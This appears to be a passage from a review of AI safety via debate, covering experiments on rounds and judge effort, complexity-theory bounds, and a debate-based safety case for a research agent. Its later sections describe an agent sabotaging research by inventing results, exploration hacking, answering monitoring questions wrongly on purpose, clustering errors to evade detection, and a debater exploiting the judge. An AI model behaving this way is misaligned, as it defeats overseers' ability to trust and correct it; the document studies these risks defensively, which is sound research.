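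Debate also made training slower. About half of the training data went to Bob rather than to improving Alice's solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. This slowdown can't be compared with the estimates for prover-estimator debate, which has different rules.

### The effect of more rounds

In most of these experiments, extra rounds made little difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared debates of two and four turns on 100 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not. The number of turns had no significant effect. Elasky and colleagues removed both rounds of rebuttals, so the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the pairs where debate helped, the verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases.

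Kenton and colleagues found an exception. With their standard judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique did not help. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob's critique helped this judge, and Alice's reply helped further. With both, Alice became almost as accurate as she did when the standard judge saw only a critique.

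The research group Arcadia Alignment tested rebuttals on 28 questions in 2026. It imitated training, without actually training a model, by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a rebuttal round raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean.

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect little from extra rounds on programming problems. If the critic names an input on which the program fails and the judge can check it, one move is enough to decide the debate, as in the one-move debate about the server routine. More rounds should help when the judge can't check an objection directly, which may be why they helped the weakened judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that their problems were too simple to benefit from longer debates.

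The extra rounds also differed from rounds of bisection because they only added more text, and no rule made the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. We can therefore learn little from the results about how bisection would work with real models.

### The judge's effort

None of these experiments measured how the judge's effort changes when debaters have more material to argue about. Experimenters usually fix that effort in advance by limiting rounds and words. Carro and colleagues' judges would have read at most 600 words even if the relevant literature had been a thousand times longer. Under such a limit, any effect of the extra material would have to appear in the judge's accuracy.

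When the text is hidden, the judge reads much less than the debaters do, because a few quotations replace a whole story. Debate therefore saves reading at that size. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the judge reads the whole problem, the whole answer and then the debate, so debate adds to the reading. In Anthropic's (2023) debate experiments, the judge similarly considered the entire argument instead of a single crucial point. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle but some questions extremely demanding to resolve.

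A fair comparison of judges' effort has to hold accuracy fixed, because a judge who does less work isn't necessarily more efficient. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as Alice learned to exploit the judge.

For each question, Arcadia Alignment paid about $500 for roughly 52,500 statements by the debaters and about $3 for the judge, or about a cent per statement and less than a hundredth of a cent per verdict. The judge was so cheap because it was a small model that gave its verdict in a single token, without written reasoning. At $20 an hour, $3 would pay for nine minutes of a person's time, less than one of Rahman and colleagues' sessions.

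### The size of the questions

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes with the ability of the models, not with the size of the question. Its debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. The models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, ranged from 1103 to 1377. On three of the datasets, more capable judges picked the right side more often, while the debaters' ability made little difference.

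Engels and colleagues extrapolate from these results to a debater rated 400 points above the judge. They estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who picked a side at random.

The table shows what each group of researchers varied.

| Experiment | Questions | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | images of 784 pixels | four or six pixels revealed |
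| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | arithmetic word problems | two or four turns, speaking order, debaters |
| Engels and colleagues | 20 from each of four datasets | ability of debaters and judges |
| Rahman and colleagues | claims about COVID-19 | judges' prior beliefs, debate or consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues | programming problems and grid puzzles | pairs of models, with or without rebuttals |
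| Kenton and colleagues | competition-style mathematics | judge's strength, number of turns, word limits |
| Carro and colleagues | pairs of statements about science and technology | people or models as judges, size of panels |
| Arcadia Alignment | programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs | number of turns, strength of selection |

None of these experiments took one kind of question and made it steadily larger, so their results cannot show a growth rate. A few rounds of debate about one story or one mathematics problem neither confirm nor refute a theorem about growth. Even if the judge does well at one size, the effort needed could rise steeply at larger sizes. Poor judging may result from poor play by the debaters, whereas the theorems assume optimal or at least competent play.

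Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of bits the judge reads grows logarithmically with the size of the question, n. They list as an open problem whether debates between real language models show this growth. Testing it would take questions of a wide range of sizes. Suppose questions of a million bits needed twice as much reading as questions of a thousand bits. That would fit logarithmic growth, because log₂ n doubles from about 10 to about 20, but it would also fit growth in proportion to n^0.1, because multiplying n by 1,000 roughly doubles n^0.1. The two predictions differ at a billion bits, where logarithmic growth requires about three times as much reading as at a thousand bits and n^0.1 requires about four times as much.

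An experiment would therefore need at least three question sizes spread over a factor of about a million, with the same judge and target accuracy at each. Questions about what a program does would suit this well, because researchers can make the input as long as they like and run the program to get the correct answer. Questions that depend on human judgement are much harder to use, because people would first have to establish the correct answer at every size without relying on the debate.

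## From a theorem to trust in one verdict

Suppose an AI company's agent writes a research paper about AI, and a debate about whether the paper contains false claims ends in the verdict that it doesn't. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the company would need to know before relying on such an agent. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

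Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. They would run it in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues expect each task to correspond to 5 to 15 days of human work. One example is choosing a rule for which context to store for reuse in software that lets a model operate a computer.

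An argument from a debate theorem to trust in the verdict on one such paper would go as follows:

1. The question belongs to a stated family of questions and has size n.
2. The theorem covers that family.
3. The costs at size n fit the budget.
4. The trained debaters play close enough to optimally.
5. So the company can trust the verdict on this question.

### Which questions the theorem covers

Buhl and colleagues define a family through an imaginary procedure, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and has a simulated person judge the end of every path. M is too large to run, and debate is meant to reach the same answer by following a single path. A debate theorem connects the verdict to M's answer, but the company needs a separate reason to think that M's answer is true.

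A debate's verdict could be wrong for several reasons. People may know some truths only from having seen many similar cases, without being able to argue for them step by step. A debater could use a term in one sense in one branch and in a different sense in another, and judges who see only the ends of branches wouldn't notice. Judges may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements and expect people to be less biased about the rest.

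The company can also partly choose the size. If a person can check each step of the research in a minute, ten eight-hour days contain 4,800 steps, but if each step takes a day, they contain ten. Bisection would then take four rounds instead of 13, but checking the last step would take a day.

Whether a theorem covers the family depends on the protocol. Doubly-efficient debate covers reasoning that people could have checked by reading all of it carefully, so it excludes hunches the agent can't spell out. Prover-estimator debate requires Alice to have stable arguments and to know the answers to her subclaims. With ten subclaims per claim, four levels give 10,000 claims at the bottom, enough for a two-week task. If a claim holds whenever six of its ten subclaims do, the stability ρ is 2.

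The precise condition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem about training is that at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions have unstable arguments, and at most the same share have arguments with subclaims that Alice can't answer. With ε = 0.02 and four levels, each share is one question in 1,600, even though Alice may answer up to one in ten wrongly under the theorem. Buhl and colleagues leave blank the place where evidence of stability would go.

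A judge's instructions can shrink the family further. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced published result without proving it, because Alice might cite results that don't exist. A correct solution could therefore lose for citing a real theorem without proof.

The proof itself can also be wrong. Buhl and colleagues based their safety case sketch on prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem was corrected in July 2026, more than a year after the first preprint. A company that relied on the theorem before the correction would have had a gap in its safety case without knowing it.

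### The budget for a two-week task

If each one-minute question has a single answer that anyone would give, a debate over 4,800 steps takes only 13 rounds of bisection. With cross-examination, the judge reads about 16 bits, 13 to locate the disputed step and three to check it, plus whatever a person has to read to judge that step. A 5-day task has 2,400 steps and takes 12 rounds, and a 15-day task has 7,200 steps and takes 13.

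But if people's answers vary, one challenge takes 19.9 million human judgements with the published constants and a sensitivity K of 1. That is more than 4,000 times as many as judging every step.

The retuned proof needs only 2,000 judgements when the plan is right 99% of the time, but it guarantees a correct verdict just 65% of the time. A 65% guarantee may be good enough for training, where errors average out over many debates, but it is a weak basis for trusting one paper. By the same arithmetic, a 90% guarantee takes about 32,000 judgements, more than six times as many as judging everything. A fixed panel of 100 experts would again limit a challenge to 100 judgements.

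An AI agent might take far more steps in 12 hours than a person takes in two weeks. The table compares the two-week task with a run of a hundred million steps, again assuming that each step takes a person a minute to judge.

| | Two-week task | Long agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4,800 | 100 million |
| Time for people to judge every step | 10 working days | 833 working years |
| Rounds of bisection | 13 | 27 |
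| Bits read by a judge who never errs | 16 | 30 |
| Judgements after a challenge, published constants, K = 1 | 19.9 million | 19.9 million |
| Judgements after a challenge, retuned for a 90% guarantee, K = 1 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

For the long run, even the published protocol saves four fifths of the human judgements. But the remaining 19.9 million would still take 166 working years, which is impractical. The retuned version would take one person about 13 weeks, which a company might accept for an important result.

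These savings depend on K staying small as the work gets longer. At a hundred million steps, K must be below about 2.2 for the published protocol to need fewer judgements than checking everything, and below about 56 for the retuned version.

The debaters' computation also has to fit the budget. If an honest debater estimates each probability by sampling, as in the published proof, the long run takes about 10¹⁶ predicted answers. At a billion answers a second, debating 12 hours of work would take about 115 days of computing. The debater wouldn't need to sample if the model could output accurate probabilities directly.

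When a question can't be settled within the budget, the debate should be able to end with that conclusion. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice may claim that the game will go on too long to resolve and then play to delay the end. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, the judge accepts that the outcome is unknown. The company would need a similar rule, so that a debater could win by showing that the paper is too complicated to assess in the time available.

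### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

Buhl and colleagues use "asymptotic guarantee" to mean an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. Here "asymptotic" refers to what happens as training converges, whereas in complexity theory it refers to what happens as questions get longer. A company with a question of 4,800 steps can avoid relying on the limit in question length by using explicit bounds for that size, but it still needs evidence that training has nearly converged.

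The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising past a set limit.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

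Debate theorems mainly support the claim that equilibrium leads to correct answers. They can also show that efficient debaters at equilibrium exist, but not that ordinary training will find them. Buhl and colleagues suspect that the search for such debaters may have "bad constants or exponents", partly because it may be hard to turn what a model knows from experience into step-by-step arguments.

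Training might also stop short of equilibrium because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but they don't know how to rule it out reliably. In the online version of the sketch, which its alignment team wrote, UK AISI strongly expects this to require new techniques for looking inside models.

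The prover-estimator theorem requires the debaters to be close enough to equilibrium that neither could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. For the two-week task, with the same values as before, this limit is about 0.0006 points per debate, although the human judgement at the end can move the payoff by up to a whole point. A hundred million steps need eight levels, which lowers the limit to about 0.00004 points. Longer questions therefore require training to converge more completely.

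Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, because a dishonest Alice should fall below a known threshold. The test works only if Bob has already adapted to her, since a dishonest Alice would also score well against a weak opponent. Stable training isn't enough evidence either, since Kenton and colleagues' debate training was stable but produced a model that solved only about three quarters of its problems.

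### From an average to one paper

Even if all four premises hold, the prover-estimator theorem limits only the average share of wrong answers. With ε = 0.02, that share is below 10%. If the company draws a question at random from the training distribution, the answer has at least a 90% chance of being correct. But if 2% of the questions are about how to monitor AI agents, Alice could answer all of them wrongly and still stay well within the limit.

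Buhl and colleagues avoid relying on any single answer by arguing that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate can't take that many in one run. Whether this works depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors were independent, about one run in five million would contain that many. But a 1% average is also consistent with 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others.

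An agent that chose when to misbehave could produce clusters of errors like this. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs but doesn't spread the errors evenly. Buhl and colleagues also propose retraining the agent at short intervals, which could interrupt a cluster if the debates detect it.

As an extra safeguard, they would debate the finished paper several times and use it only if every debate came out in its favour. Repetition helps little if the same lie succeeds each time for the same reason. Li and colleagues designed a protocol that avoids this problem, and its guarantee holds for each question separately.

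In the protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Suppose she says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on the topic support it, where a majority would be enough. If there is no such majority, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the assumption. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so he has about a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim, which they then debate in the same way. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error could have reversed the result. Bob would have objected that her argument was too sensitive, and she would have lost.

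In general, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so one debate with d levels exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For the two-week task with ρ = 2, that probability is at least one in 16. A false claim then has less than a 1% chance of surviving 72 debates, whatever Alice does. Each debate ends with one human judgement, and the 72 judgements take little more than an hour. For a hundred million steps, the same protection takes 1,177 debates, or about 20 hours of judgements.

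If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 10 and the two-week task needs about 46,000 debates, more than the 10,000 checks needed to verify every claim at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that this dependence on ρ is unavoidable if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking one question at a time. For a four-level argument with ρ = 2 at every step, Bob and the judge together need at least 16 questions to reach 99% reliability, so the protocol is within a factor of five of the best possible.

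Bob's part is simple enough for an ordinary program. He checks how sensitive the argument is and draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate, without knowing which subclaims are false. Nobody has to train him to play well, so the guarantee against lies no longer depends on near-optimal play. Alice still has to be capable, or she will lose even when she is right.

The guarantee requires the people at the end of each debate to answer correctly. Someone also has to confirm that the subclaims settle the claim above them, which could take as many as 288 checks over the 72 debates.

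The 1% is the chance that a false claim survives. The chance that a surviving claim is false also depends on how often the agent lies, so the company needs an estimate of that to know how far to trust one verdict. If honest papers always pass and one paper in ten contains a false claim, only about one in 900 of the papers that pass will contain one. If 99 papers in 100 contain a false claim, so will about half of those that pass.

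### What people conclude from the class results

Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes as a guide to designing debate. They take the PSPACE result to indicate that, with a good enough judge, debate is limited almost only by the debaters' ability. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people are good enough judges and whether training can find near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues propose telling one debater to be honest and the other to lie. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy in that setting.

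Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, ranked alignment proposals by the complexity classes that each had been proved to reach with optimal models. Imitating people reaches P, ordinary debate reaches PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP. Some versions of other proposals reach every problem that any algorithm can solve. Hubinger regards the ranking as a way to get a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory, and proofs about optimal play are the relevant evidence for that.

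One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, nobody can build the optimal models in the ranking, and safety arguments about those models don't apply to real ones. Hubinger agreed that such arguments don't necessarily carry over to real models and said people would need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Another participant pointed out that a person can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

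The objection is weaker for questions of a fixed size, because any finite set of questions is in P. It then depends on whether anyone has the resources to build debaters that play well enough at that size. The later protocols partly meet the demand for guarantees about realistic debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater to polynomial time, and the prover-estimator theorem allows for play slightly worse than optimal.

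In their paper on how many bits the judge reads, Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that their logarithmic bound has "concrete practical implications" because the human effort required grows with log n, however complex the problem is. The table supports this for a judge who never errs, since going from 4,800 steps to a hundred million raises the number of bits read only from 16 to 30. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds when the debaters are limited or when the judge is a model whose workings they can't see. They call for measuring how the number of bits grows in debates between real language models.

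Beth Barnes, who helped discover the obfuscated arguments problem, puts more weight on experiments. In the discussion below the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but said it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She sees the difficulty as accepting long, honest arguments at the same time, and she doesn't think the protocol does this for her original examples. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, replied that most people who knew about the problem probably hadn't realised that it threatened only usefulness, so the result should change their minds more.

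Barnes wrote this in 2025, before Li and colleagues published their protocol, which also rejects highly sensitive arguments. Their lower bound supports her view that the difficulty is real, because it shows that no protocol of this kind can check such arguments efficiently.

She would be persuaded by a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. She would also like to see experiments in which well-informed, well-trained judges reach the correct answer very reliably. A statistically significant improvement over a baseline would not be enough. Irving agreed and added that experiments since her original work had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

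Meeting this standard for two-week tasks would take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that debate is right at least 99% of the time, researchers would need to test it on about 300 questions without a single wrong verdict. If a person needs ten working days to establish each correct answer independently, all 300 would take that person about 12 years.
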